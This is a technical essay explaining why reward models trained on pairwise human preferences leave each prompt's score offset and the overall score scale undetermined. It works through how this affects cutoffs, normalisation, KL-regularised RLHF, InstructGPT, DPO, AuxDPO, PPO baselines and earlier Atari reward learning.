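# The Unidentified Offset and Scale of Learned Rewards

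## What pairwise comparisons reveal about a reward, and what they leave open

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x,y), meant to track how much people would like that response to that prompt. Developers use this score in place of human judges, who could never read everything a training run produces. They train language models to increase the score, filter datasets by it, and use it in best-of-n sampling, which draws several responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Some systems also withhold responses that score too low.

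Most reward models are trained on choices in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, without rating either. These choices provide information about the difference in score between the two responses, but not about the general level of scores for that prompt. The unit of that difference depends on an assumption about how erratic people's choices were. Statisticians call a quantity unidentified when no amount of the available kind of data can determine it. A reward model trained on choices has an unidentified offset, C(x), which can differ from prompt to prompt, and an unidentified scale, which is how large a difference in score corresponds to given odds of preference. Many uses of the scores don't depend on either, but in others an arbitrary offset or scale determines which responses a system keeps.

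### From a choice to a loss

Reward models are part of a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The offset and scale come from the second step.

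The raw material there is a long list of triples, each with a prompt x, the response y⁺ that the labeller chose and the response y⁻ that the labeller rejected. Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every item a positive strength p, and item 1 beats item 2 with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Zermelo introduced the idea in 1929, and Bradley and Terry proposed it independently in 1952, according to the short history in *Bayesian Bradley-Terry Framework for Ranking Multi-Indicator Entities* (2026). Write each strength as p = eʳ, divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the first strength, and the probability becomes

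P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half.

The network is usually a language model with a small addition. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the same book, describes a linear layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token into one number. Developers then fit the whole thing by maximum likelihood: they adjust the weights so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For a single comparison the quantity to minimise is

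loss = −log σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) )

If the chosen response scores one point above the rejected one, the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores one point below, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset.

Solving the formula for the difference gives r₁ − r₂ = log(P/(1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds. A difference of 1 therefore means odds of about 2.7 to 1, a difference of 2 means 7.4 to 1 (88%), and a difference of 3 means 20 to 1 (95%). A single score of 2.0 doesn't correspond to any probability without the score of a second response to the same prompt.

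### The offset

Take any function C of the prompt and define a new reward r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x). Then

r′(x,y⁺) − r′(x,y⁻) = r(x,y⁺) + C(x) − r(x,y⁻) − C(x) = r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)

The loss depends only on this difference, so r and r′ have the same loss on every comparison, however many comparisons the developers collect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the Bradley–Terry model underdetermined for this reason. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that C can depend on anything that all the responses to a prompt have in common, not only on the prompt itself. They also note that a reward model's accuracy on pairs, which the usual benchmarks report, is identical for r and r′. A developer who trains a reward model and tests it in the standard way can therefore learn nothing about its offsets.

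Introductions to the Bradley–Terry model tend to mention only a weaker fact, that adding the same constant to every score changes no win probability. This is the case where C(x) is the same for every prompt, and it is the least troublesome because it preserves every ranking, including rankings of responses to different prompts. In general, C(x) can take a different value for each prompt, so with ten thousand prompts there are ten thousand free constants.

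The difference comes from which items are compared. In a chess league, a chain of games connects every player to every other, so fixing one number determines all the scores. Statisticians commonly require the scores to sum to zero. The Elo system uses other conventions. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which rates snapshots of language models against each other, sets one reference rating to zero and uses a unit in which 400 points mean odds of ten to one. It also warns that ratings from separate arenas cannot simply be subtracted, and for a reward model every prompt is a separate arena. Responses to a question about tax law are compared with each other, as are responses to a request for a poem, but no chain of comparisons connects the two groups. *ResponseRank* (2025) states the general condition for a fixed set of items: the data determine the scores up to a single constant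 when the graph of comparisons is connected (strictly, when a chain of wins leads from any item to any other). In ordinary preference data, this graph has at least as many disconnected parts as there are prompts.

A trained network still returns a definite number for every prompt, so something other than the labels must settle C(x). If P is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, the loss falls at rate 1 − P as the chosen score rises or the rejected score falls. These effects cancel when both scores rise or fall by the same amount, so the comparisons don't determine the pair's overall level. That level still drifts during training because both scores come from the same weights, and a step that raises one score by more than it lowers the other shifts their midpoint. The final midpoint depends on the starting weights, the order of the data and what the network has learned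 from similar prompts.

Pairwise comparisons leave the offset C(x) arbitrary, but the offset a reward model learns is not random. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, from the prompt alone, the average score that a language model's responses would receive. By the algebra above, that average includes C(x) and need not be learnable. They took 4,000 prompts on coding, mathematics, instruction following and general chat, drew 32 responses to each from five language models, and fitted a linear predictor to a numerical summary of the prompt's text. For one reward model, OpenAssistant-RM, the predictor explained 46% to 59% of the variance in average score on prompts held out from the fit. Within single categories it explained less, from 19% to 50%. They suggest two reasons why the average is predictable,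 and call both speculation. Training data usually contain many prompts with few responses each, which may push a pretrained network towards one common scale. Some responses, such as refusals, may also get low scores whatever the prompt.

Scores can be predictable without being correct, though. A network could give systematically higher scores to short prompts for no good reason, and a linear predictor would pick that up too. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts on the validation part of HelpSteer2, a public set of responses with human ratings. The share was 0.45, 0.53 and 0.64 for three reward models trained on pairwise choices, but about zero for the human ratings of the same responses.

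### The scale

The scale of a learned reward needs more careful treatment because part of it is real information. Suppose each response has a true utility u(x,y), and a labeller picks y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(k[u(x,y₁) − u(x,y₂)]). When k is large, the labeller almost always picks the better response, and when k is near zero, the choice is nearly random. Comparisons identify only the product of k and the difference in utility, since doubling all utilities and halving k leaves every probability unchanged. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) faces this problem when estimating how much weight a person gives to each of several rewards, and resolves it by requiring the weights to sum to one. Developers of reward models instead set k = 1, so the scale of the scores also reflects how noisy the labeller's choices are. Under this convention, a difference of 1 means a 73% preference, which would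 be a difference of 174 points on the Elo scale.

The meaning of k depends on where the randomness in the choices comes from. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) includes a derivation in which labellers make no errors. Each response has a fixed utility, each labeller adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the higher total, and the only randomness is in which labeller gets the pair. If the difference between a labeller's two biases follows the standard logistic distribution, the choice probabilities match the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. If the biases are spread more widely by a factor of b, the formula divides the utility difference by b, a constant that the utilities can again absorb. A small k may therefore reflect careless labelling or careful labellers with different tastes, and we cannot tell which from the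 choices alone.

Two labelling teams with different noise will produce reward models in different units. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a useful example. Doubling the noise has the same effect as halving every difference in quality, so labellers who got a pair right 90% of the time now get it right 75% of the time, and the odds of a correct label fall from 9:1 to 3:1. Suppose a careful team and a hurried team with twice the noise label the same pairs, and we train one reward model on each set of labels. For that pair, the first model will show a difference of log 9, or 2.2 points, and the second a difference of log 3, or 1.1. Each model fits its own team's labels accurately, and given enough data the two models agree on the order of every pair. But a rule such as "discard any response more than 1.5 points below the best one" removes the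 weaker response under the first model and keeps it under the second.

The noise can also vary within one dataset. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) gives each person a separate noise parameter, and for each person its procedure estimates the true parameter multiplied by that person's consistency. If labellers are more certain about arithmetic than about poetry, k varies with the prompt, and a single reward model has a larger unit for some prompts than for others. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats the labeller's attention and default habits (such as a liking for concise answers) as unknowns alongside the reward, and finds that a continuum of combinations fits the same choices equally well.

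Perfectly consistent labels contain no information about a reward's scale. The size of the gap between two responses can be measured only from how often people mistakenly prefer the worse one. A pair on which people split 60 to 40 is closer than one on which they split 95 to 5, but if the better response always wins, the data show only the order. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this for comparisons between sequences of actions, where noisy comparisons constrain the reward more tightly than noiseless ones. The result requires unlimited data and noise of exactly the assumed form, and they note that many other kinds of noise would not have this property.

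When a pair has a unanimous winner, the loss has no minimum. It is 0.31 at a reward difference of 1, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, and it keeps falling as the difference grows. The fitted difference therefore grows for as long as training continues, and the scale of the finished model depends partly on when training stopped. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes this as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models, in which probabilities approach 1 and score margins grow too large, and adds a penalty to the loss that guarantees a finite optimum.

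In practice, almost every pair is unanimous because it has only one label. Sun and colleagues observe that a typical preference dataset compares each response exactly once, whereas the public leaderboard on which people vote between chatbots had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models. The scores stay moderate because the network cannot memorise each pair separately. It has to use the same weights for similar pairs that were labelled differently, and it estimates the noise from the disagreement among them. Early stopping also keeps the scores moderate. Lambert reports that developers most often go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting. A larger network or a second pass over the data could change the unit of the scores even if people's preferences stayed the same.

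All of this assumes that some set of scores fits the choices. Suppose people prefer A to B with log odds of 1, and B to C with log odds of 1. If scores fit these choices, people must prefer A to C with log odds of 2, or 88% of the time. If the true figure is 73%, no scores fit. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives an exact test (the log odds must sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons) and shows that scores which pass it are unique up to an additive constant. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when choices fail the test, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward depends on which responses the developers sampled for comparison. Even the differences within a prompt are then partly an artefact of data collection. The test cannot be applied within a prompt when a dataset has only two responses per prompt, because their comparisons contain no loops.

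### Two prompts, four responses

Suppose prompt A has responses A1 and A2, with scores of 2.0 and 1.0, and prompt B has responses B1 and B2, with scores of 0.5 and −0.5. Adding 3 to both scores for prompt B means choosing the offsets C(A) = 0 and C(B) = 3.

| Response | Original score | Score with the offset |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| B2 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

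Nothing changes within either prompt. A1 still beats A2 with probability σ(1), or 73%, and B1 still beats B2 with the same probability. Best-of-2 still returns A1 for the first prompt and B1 for the second. If labellers chose A1 and B1, the loss on each comparison is 0.31 in both columns.

The shift changes results that depend on comparing scores across prompts. With a cutoff of 1.5, only A1 passes on the original scores, while A1, B1 and B2 pass after the shift, including the response that originally scored lowest. If all four responses are ranked together and the top two are kept, the original scores select A1 and A2, and the shifted scores select B1 and B2. The comparisons give no grounds for treating the first column as the true scores and the second as a corrupted copy. Ratings of single responses could decide between the columns, since they record a level as well as a gap.

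Changing the scale causes different problems. Doubling the four original scores gives 4.0, 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0. The best-of-2 picks and the joint ranking stay the same, but A2 now clears the cutoff of 1.5. The predicted win probabilities also rise from 73% to 88%, unless k is halved.

Skalse and colleagues' general criterion is that a use of a learned reward is safe when all the reward functions that fit the data equally well lead to the same outcome. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski apply this criterion to offsets in a list of common operations. The same kind of list can also cover scale and KL-regularised training, in which a developer maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point. In this training, an offset does not change the optimum, while doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β.

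| Operation | Effect of an offset for each prompt | Effect of multiplying all scores by one positive factor |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the better of two responses to a prompt, or best-of-n | None | None |
| Comparing two language models by average score on the same prompts | None | Changes the size of the gap, not its direction |
| Reading a score difference as a win probability | None | Changes the probability, unless k changes to match |
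| KL-regularised training with a fixed β | None on the optimal policy | Changes how far the policy moves |
| Adding the scores of two reward models, then ranking within a prompt | None | Changes their relative weight, if only one model's scores are rescaled |
| Taking the minimum or median of several reward models' scores | Can change the ranking, if the models have different offsets | Can change the ranking, if only some models' scores are rescaled |
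| Keeping the top share of responses across many prompts | Can change which responses stay | None |
| Accepting every response above a fixed cutoff | Can change which responses pass | Can change which responses pass |

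## Training against a learned reward: InstructGPT and Direct Preference Optimization

The third step of reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the reward model's scores to train a language model. Researchers call the model under training the policy, and write π(y|x) for the probability that it answers prompt x with response y. Training starts from a copy of the instruction-following model, the reference policy π_ref, and adjusts the weights to maximise

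average of r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over the policy's own responses. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The constant β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, included the penalty partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are valid.

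Although this objective uses single scores rather than differences, an offset cancels out of its optimum, as the following derivation shows.

### The optimal policy

For each prompt, define

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities in π* add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). If we put this into the objective in place of the reward, π_ref cancels and the objective for that prompt becomes

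β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Training cannot change Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π = π*, where the divergence is zero. The optimal policy's probabilities are the reference policy's probabilities, each multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that they add up to one.

Adding an offset C(x) to the scores multiplies every term in the sum, and therefore Z(x), by exp(C(x)/β), so π* stays the same. The offset raises the average score by C(x) whatever the policy does, because every response to the prompt receives it and the policy doesn't choose its prompts. This means the offset doesn't change which policy is best, even among those available to a network with too few weights to represent π* exactly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities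 here, is invariant only to constant shifts. So at a fixed β, offsets are the only changes to a reward that leave the optimal policy unchanged.

Multiplying the scores by k turns exp(r/β) into exp(kr/β), which is the same as dividing β by k. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, and one scores a point higher than the other. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring response 73% probability and the other 27%. Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing. Either doubling both scores or halving β changes the split to 88% and 12%, and raises the KL divergence from the reference policy from 0.11 to 0.33.

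Noise in the labels has the same effect. In the earlier example, the reward gap for the same pair of responses was 2.2 points with the careful labelling team and 1.1 with the hurried one. If the reference policy is equally likely to give either response, the optimal split at β = 1 is 90 to 10 under the careful team's reward model and 75 to 25 under the hurried team's. A developer who changes labelling teams but keeps β fixed in effect changes the strength of the penalty.

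Real training uses much smaller values of β and usually stops before reaching the optimum. At β = 0.05, a common setting, a one-point difference in reward multiplies the odds between two responses by e²⁰, or about 485 million. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum in a test with a known reward and found that their policies were still well below it after two million training samples, although longer training closed most of the gap.

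### Choosing the unit of the scores

In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence between the two policies near a target, which was 6 for a task on vivid description and 10 for one on positive sentiment. They raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% at each update. They did this because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference policy. The adjustment also removes most of the dependence on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score moves β towards twice the value it would otherwise reach. But Lambert reports that most modern implementations keep β fixed, so the scale still matters.

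The other common remedy is to normalise the scores. Most open-source implementations subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation before training, according to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025). Dividing the scores by s without changing the penalty is the same as multiplying β by s.

A standard deviation computed over many prompts also reintroduces the offsets, because it includes variation between prompts, part of which is arbitrary, as well as variation between responses to the same prompt. If a share p of the variance lies between prompts, the overall standard deviation is 1/√(1 − p) times the within-prompt standard deviation. For the three pairwise-trained models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured, p ranges from 0.45 to 0.64, so this factor is between 1.35 and 1.67. Two reward models with identical reward differences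 within every prompt can therefore have different effective values of β after normalisation, only because their offsets vary by different amounts.

### InstructGPT's shift

InstructGPT was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. According to its preprint, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors wrote example responses (demonstrations) and ranked between four and nine model responses to each prompt. OpenAI trained a six-billion-parameter reward model on all the pairs in these rankings. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI added a constant to the reward model's output so that the demonstrations scored zero on average. OpenAI's stated reason was that shifting all the scores by the same amount does not change the reward model's loss.

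Without such a step, the average score after training is arbitrary. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduces an earlier OpenAI project on summarising forum posts, and trains reward models of three sizes with four random seeds each. The table shows the mean ± standard deviation across seeds.

| Size of reward model | Average score | Spread of scores (standard deviation) | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
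|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2.11 ± 0.94 | 1.66 ± 0.09 | 62.8% ± 0.2 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.93 ± 2.39 | 1.36 ± 0.21 | 66.9% ± 0.3 |
| 6.9 billion | 4.78 ± 1.55 | 1.91 ± 0.08 | 68.9% ± 0.4 |

Changing only the seed moved the average score by a point or more but hardly affected accuracy. The spread of scores varied much less than the average, which fits the argument that noisy comparisons identify the scale (for a fixed noise assumption) but not the level.

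InstructGPT's shift removes this accidental average by subtracting one number from every score. This does not change the optimal policy, the scale, or the differences between prompts. If the demonstrations for two prompts score 4 and −2, their mean is 1, and the shift changes the scores to 3 and −3. The average is now zero, but the scores are still six points apart. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) says that earlier work normalised rewards to an average of zero "for all x", which reads as a separate correction for each prompt. The InstructGPT preprint describes only a single overall mean.

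The shift can still change what training produces, because training code often contains fixed numbers such as a penalty of −1 or a limit on the size of a score. It also makes scores easier to interpret, since a positive score is then above the average score of the demonstrations. A positive score indicates a better response only on average, because a bad response can score above zero if its prompt has a large positive offset.

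A penalty on large scores sets the zero differently. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) reports that the distribution of scores was volatile while the reward model was training, and adds a loss term that penalises squared scores, treating them as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. If a pair of scores has midpoint m and gap d, the sum of their squares is 2m² + d²/2. The comparison loss doesn't depend on m, so even a weak penalty pulls the midpoint towards zero. It also shrinks the gap a little. The penalty therefore sets a separate zero for each prompt, halfway between the responses that labellers compared, so a prompt with two excellent responses gets the same midpoint as a prompt with two useless ones.

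### DPO and the implicit reward

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and it can do so because comparisons leave the offset open. Rafailov and colleagues start from the rearranged formula for the optimal policy:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) exactly for a language model, since it sums over every possible response. But β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of the difference between two scores. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

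loss = −log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) )

The implicit reward is β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is positive for responses that have become more likely since training began and negative for those that have become less likely.

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when their difference depends only on the prompt. This sorts all reward functions into classes. Members of a class predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy, so it is enough to find one of them. Under mild assumptions every class contains an implicit reward, which we can reach from any member by subtracting β log Z(x). Since the policy's probabilities must add up to one, it satisfies

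Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) = 1

For each prompt, exp(r/β) has an average of 1 over responses drawn from the reference policy. Only one reward function in each equivalence class meets this condition, so DPO fixes the reward's zero point separately for every prompt.

The four responses from the previous section show what this zero means. Suppose that β = 1 and the reference policy assigns equal probability to the two responses to each prompt.

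| Response | Original score | Score with the offset | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| A2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.62 |
| B1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.38 |
| B2 | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.62 |

The implicit reward is the same whichever column of scores we start from, so the arbitrary offset has gone, along with any real difference in quality between the prompts. B1 would have an implicit reward of 0.38 even if both responses to prompt B were useless, because the implicit reward measures only how much training has favoured a response over the reference policy's other responses to that prompt.

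The implicit reward also depends on how likely the response was under the reference policy. No probability can exceed one, so the implicit reward can be at most β log(1/π_ref(y|x)). If the reference policy answers an easy sum correctly 99% of the time, the correct answer can score at most about 0.01β. A mediocre poem that the reference policy writes once in a thousand attempts can score up to about 6.9β. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that changing the offsets can move the share of reward variance that lies between prompts anywhere from zero up to one without changing the pairwise loss. DPO's convention fixes one of these values without using human judgements of quality.

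In DPO, the comparisons leave another level undetermined, this time within a prompt, because each comparison relates two responses to each other but not to anything else the policy could write. In the summarisation experiments of *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses both generally fell during training. The loss does not penalise such a shared fall, as *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) proves for pairwise losses in general. But exp(r/β) must still average one, so if the rewards of both responses in a pair fall below zero, other responses to the same prompt, which labellers may never have seen, must have become more likely.

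### AuxDPO and limited networks

The claim that every class contains an implicit reward assumes a policy that can represent any set of probabilities. A real network has far fewer weights than there are possible pairs of prompts and responses, so raising the probability of one response changes the probability of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest implicit reward that the network can represent. Which one is closest depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

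They give an example with one prompt and three responses, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Raising the first response's probability therefore lowers the second's. All three start equally likely, for an average reward of 2. If almost all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises θ to fit them. At β = 1 it ends close to θ = 1, with probabilities of 67%, 9% and 24%. The second response, which is the best, is now the least likely, and the average reward has fallen to 1.85. More data of the same kind would not help. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would lower θ instead, because moving probability from the second response to the first reduces the average reward.

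Gopalan and colleagues then work out which changes to the reward leave the reinforcement learning solution unchanged for a limited network. They consider the small movements from the reference policy that a large β produces. A change δ(x,y) to the reward has no effect if δ(x,y) · g(x,y) averages to zero over the reference policy's responses, where g(x,y) is the direction in the network's weights that makes response y more likely. Every offset C(x) meets this condition, but for a limited network, other changes do too. In the example, a small change in θ moves probability between the first two responses and doesn't change the probability of the third, so the third response's score can take any value without affecting the solution.

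Their method, AuxDPO, gives each response in the training data an adjustable number δ. It adds these numbers to the implicit rewards inside the DPO loss, and a penalty keeps them close to changes that would leave the reinforcement learning solution unchanged. In the example, δ can account for the low score of the third response, which leaves θ free to fit the comparison between the first two. The improvement comes from the additional changes that a limited network allows, not from offsets, which cancel in DPO's loss.

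Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They used two test sets, and trained each model either on part of the same test set or on UltraFeedback, a separate preference dataset. They measured accuracy as how often a model gave the better of two responses the higher score. AuxDPO improved accuracy more than DPO did in all twelve combinations of model, test set and training data, although another variant, IPO, did better than AuxDPO in one.

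They also tested the largest model, Llama3.1-8B, on MMLU-Pro questions, which cover academic and professional subjects. It answered 25.4% correctly before training. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. With DPO, accuracy fell below the starting level in five of the ten subjects listed, including law and history, while AuxDPO improved all ten. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, the gap was smaller, with DPO reaching 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. In their ICLR 2026 talk, Gopalan and colleagues described AuxDPO as moving DPO towards the reinforcement learning solution. But the language-model experiments compare AuxDPO only with DPO and two DPO variants, so they don't show how close it gets to that solution.

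### Noise in the gradient

The offset cancels in the optimal policy, but training approaches that policy through sampled responses, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In their simplest form, policy-gradient methods such as PPO multiply each response's score by the direction in the weights that makes the response more likely. Adding the offset C(x) to the scores changes each product but not their expected value.

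Suppose a prompt has two equally likely responses, with scores of 1 and 0, and the policy has one adjustable number that raises the probability of the better response. A sample of the better response contributes 0.5 to the update, and a sample of the worse one contributes 0, for an average of 0.25. If we add 10 to both scores, the contributions become 5.5 and −5. The average is still 0.25, but the standard deviation is 21 times larger, so estimating the average with the same precision takes 441 times as many samples. Subtracting the mean score for the prompt makes both contributions 0.25, with or without the offset.

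A number subtracted in this way is called a baseline. PPO usually gets it from a second network, the value function, which predicts the score the policy will receive. It must learn the offset for every kind of prompt, and any error adds noise to the updates. InstructGPT initialised its value function from the reward model, so the value function began with some information about the offsets. Rafailov and colleagues mention a simpler baseline, the score of a human-written response to the same prompt. Subtracting it removes the offset exactly, because both scores include it, but adds variation from the quality of the human response.

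Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, point out that PPO can produce different policies from two reward models that encode the same preferences. Their alternative, P3O, draws two responses to each prompt and uses only the difference between the scores, which cancels the offset. (Group-based methods such as GRPO subtract the mean score of several responses.) P3O achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than PPO and DPO. But it also updates on whole responses instead of individual tokens, so removing the offset may account for only part of the gain.

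### Fixed penalties and clipping

The offset cancels only if every response to the prompt receives it. A fixed penalty given in place of the learned reward breaks this condition. Ziegler and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to continuations that had no full stop in the required range, and to summaries without a line break in the right place. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* gives the same reward to summaries that never reach the end-of-text token. Its reward model learned to score a response only at that token, so an unfinished summary has no meaningful score. Lambert also warns that truncated answers receive unpredictable scores.

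Suppose a finished response scores 1, an unfinished one receives a fixed penalty of −1, and the reference policy gives both with equal probability. At β = 1, the optimal policy finishes 88% of the time. An offset of −3 on the prompt lowers the finished response's score to −2 but leaves the penalty at −1. The unfinished response now scores higher, so the optimal policy finishes only 27% of the time.

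Shifting the average score to zero makes this less likely, which is one practical benefit of InstructGPT's step. Ziegler and colleagues also set the variance to one, so their penalty was one standard deviation below the starting model's average. The summarisation models above have standard deviations from 1.4 to 1.9, so even after centring, a penalty of −1 is less than one standard deviation below the average. In both cases, prompts with very low offsets can still have finished responses that score below the penalty.

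Clipping replaces any score beyond a limit with the limit itself, which can erase the difference between two responses' scores. Suppose the upper limit is 2. If responses B1 and B2 score 0.5 and −0.5, clipping leaves their one-point gap intact. Adding the offset of 3 raises the scores to 3.5 and 2.5, which clipping reduces to 2, so the policy can't learn to prefer B1 from these rewards. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) recommends normalising and clipping rewards to stabilise PPO, but reports that a good limit is hard to find in a few trials and advises a loose one.

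### A scale that differs by prompt

When the labellers' consistency k varies with the prompt, the effective penalty is β/k(x), so the same β constrains the policy more on some prompts than on others. Suppose k is 3 for arithmetic and 0.5 for poetry. For two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy and whose utilities differ by one, the optimal split at β = 1 is 95 to 5 in arithmetic and 62 to 38 in poetry.

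Whether this is a fault depends on the source of the noise. Staying close to the reference policy is reasonable if people have different tastes in poetry, but if the poetry labellers were careless, the policy learns too little from their labels. Changing β would not correct this, because it affects both kinds of prompt.

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which concerns image generators, normalises rewards separately for each prompt, using a running mean and standard deviation. This removes both the offset and the differences in scale, but it also enlarges trivial differences on prompts where all the outputs are about equally good.

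### Tasks of different lengths

Learned rewards were used in games and robotics before language models, and in those settings the offset can change which behaviour is best. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot. Their reward model scores every time step, and comparing the two clips' total scores predicts which clip people will choose.

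An Atari clip has 25 steps, so adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds 25c to both clips' totals and leaves the predicted choice unchanged. But the agent learns to maximise the total reward over a whole episode, such as one game, and in an episode of T steps the constant adds c·T. This adds the same amount to every total if all episodes have the same length, but if the agent's behaviour affects the length, a positive c rewards longer episodes and a negative c rewards shorter ones.

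For example, suppose playing well earns 0.1 per step for 100 steps, a total of 10, and crashing after 10 steps earns a total of 1. Adding c = −1 at each step changes the totals to −90 and −9, so crashing becomes the better choice. Both versions of the reward predict human choices between clips equally well. This problem doesn't arise when a language model receives one score for a complete response, because the offset is added only once, however long the response is.

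Christiano and colleagues normalised the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, which was 1 in the robotics tasks and 0.05 in the Atari games. They noted that comparisons don't determine the offset of the rewards. They explained that, instead of setting the standard deviation, they could have adjusted the learning rate and the entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. The bonus works much like a KL penalty whose reference policy chooses actions uniformly at random, so its effect also depends on the scale of the rewards.

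They usually trained three reward models and normalised each one separately before averaging. Different offsets would have done little harm, since they would only have added a constant to the average. Without separate normalising, however, different scales would have given the model with the widest range of scores the most influence.

A mean reward of zero makes an average step worth the same as no step, but the average depends on which behaviour was used to calculate it. If the agent improves while the zero stays fixed, its typical step becomes positive and longer episodes earn more total reward. A mean of zero therefore does not determine how long an episode should be. Christiano and colleagues did not test this effect, because they had removed all variable-length episodes. They did so because the end of an episode reveals information about the task. For example, a robot whose episode stops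 when it falls can learn to stay upright without any human feedback. They replaced these endings with penalties and, in Atari, let the agent experience one continuous episode.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues kept this arrangement for nine games but used a single reward model. Every 100,000 steps, they normalised its rewards to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the clips labelled so far. They chose 0.05 by experiment and reported that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of rewards. One likely reason is that their training also included a term that pushed the estimated value of an expert's actions above that of the alternatives by a fixed margin of 1. Rescaling the rewards would have changed the size of this margin relative to them.

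With the endings removed, the agent never learned to surface in Seaquest, a game in which a submarine must surface for air. Ibarz and colleagues explain that the penalty for losing a game was too small to outweigh the extra time the agent gained for shooting enemies by staying under water. The agent scored about 500 points, against 12,400 for the same algorithm trained on the game's real score, although they also report that the comparisons failed to capture how much more rescuing divers was worth than shooting enemies. Whether a fixed penalty deters an agent from ending a game depends on the total reward it can earn in the time it saves, and comparisons of short clips don't determine that total.

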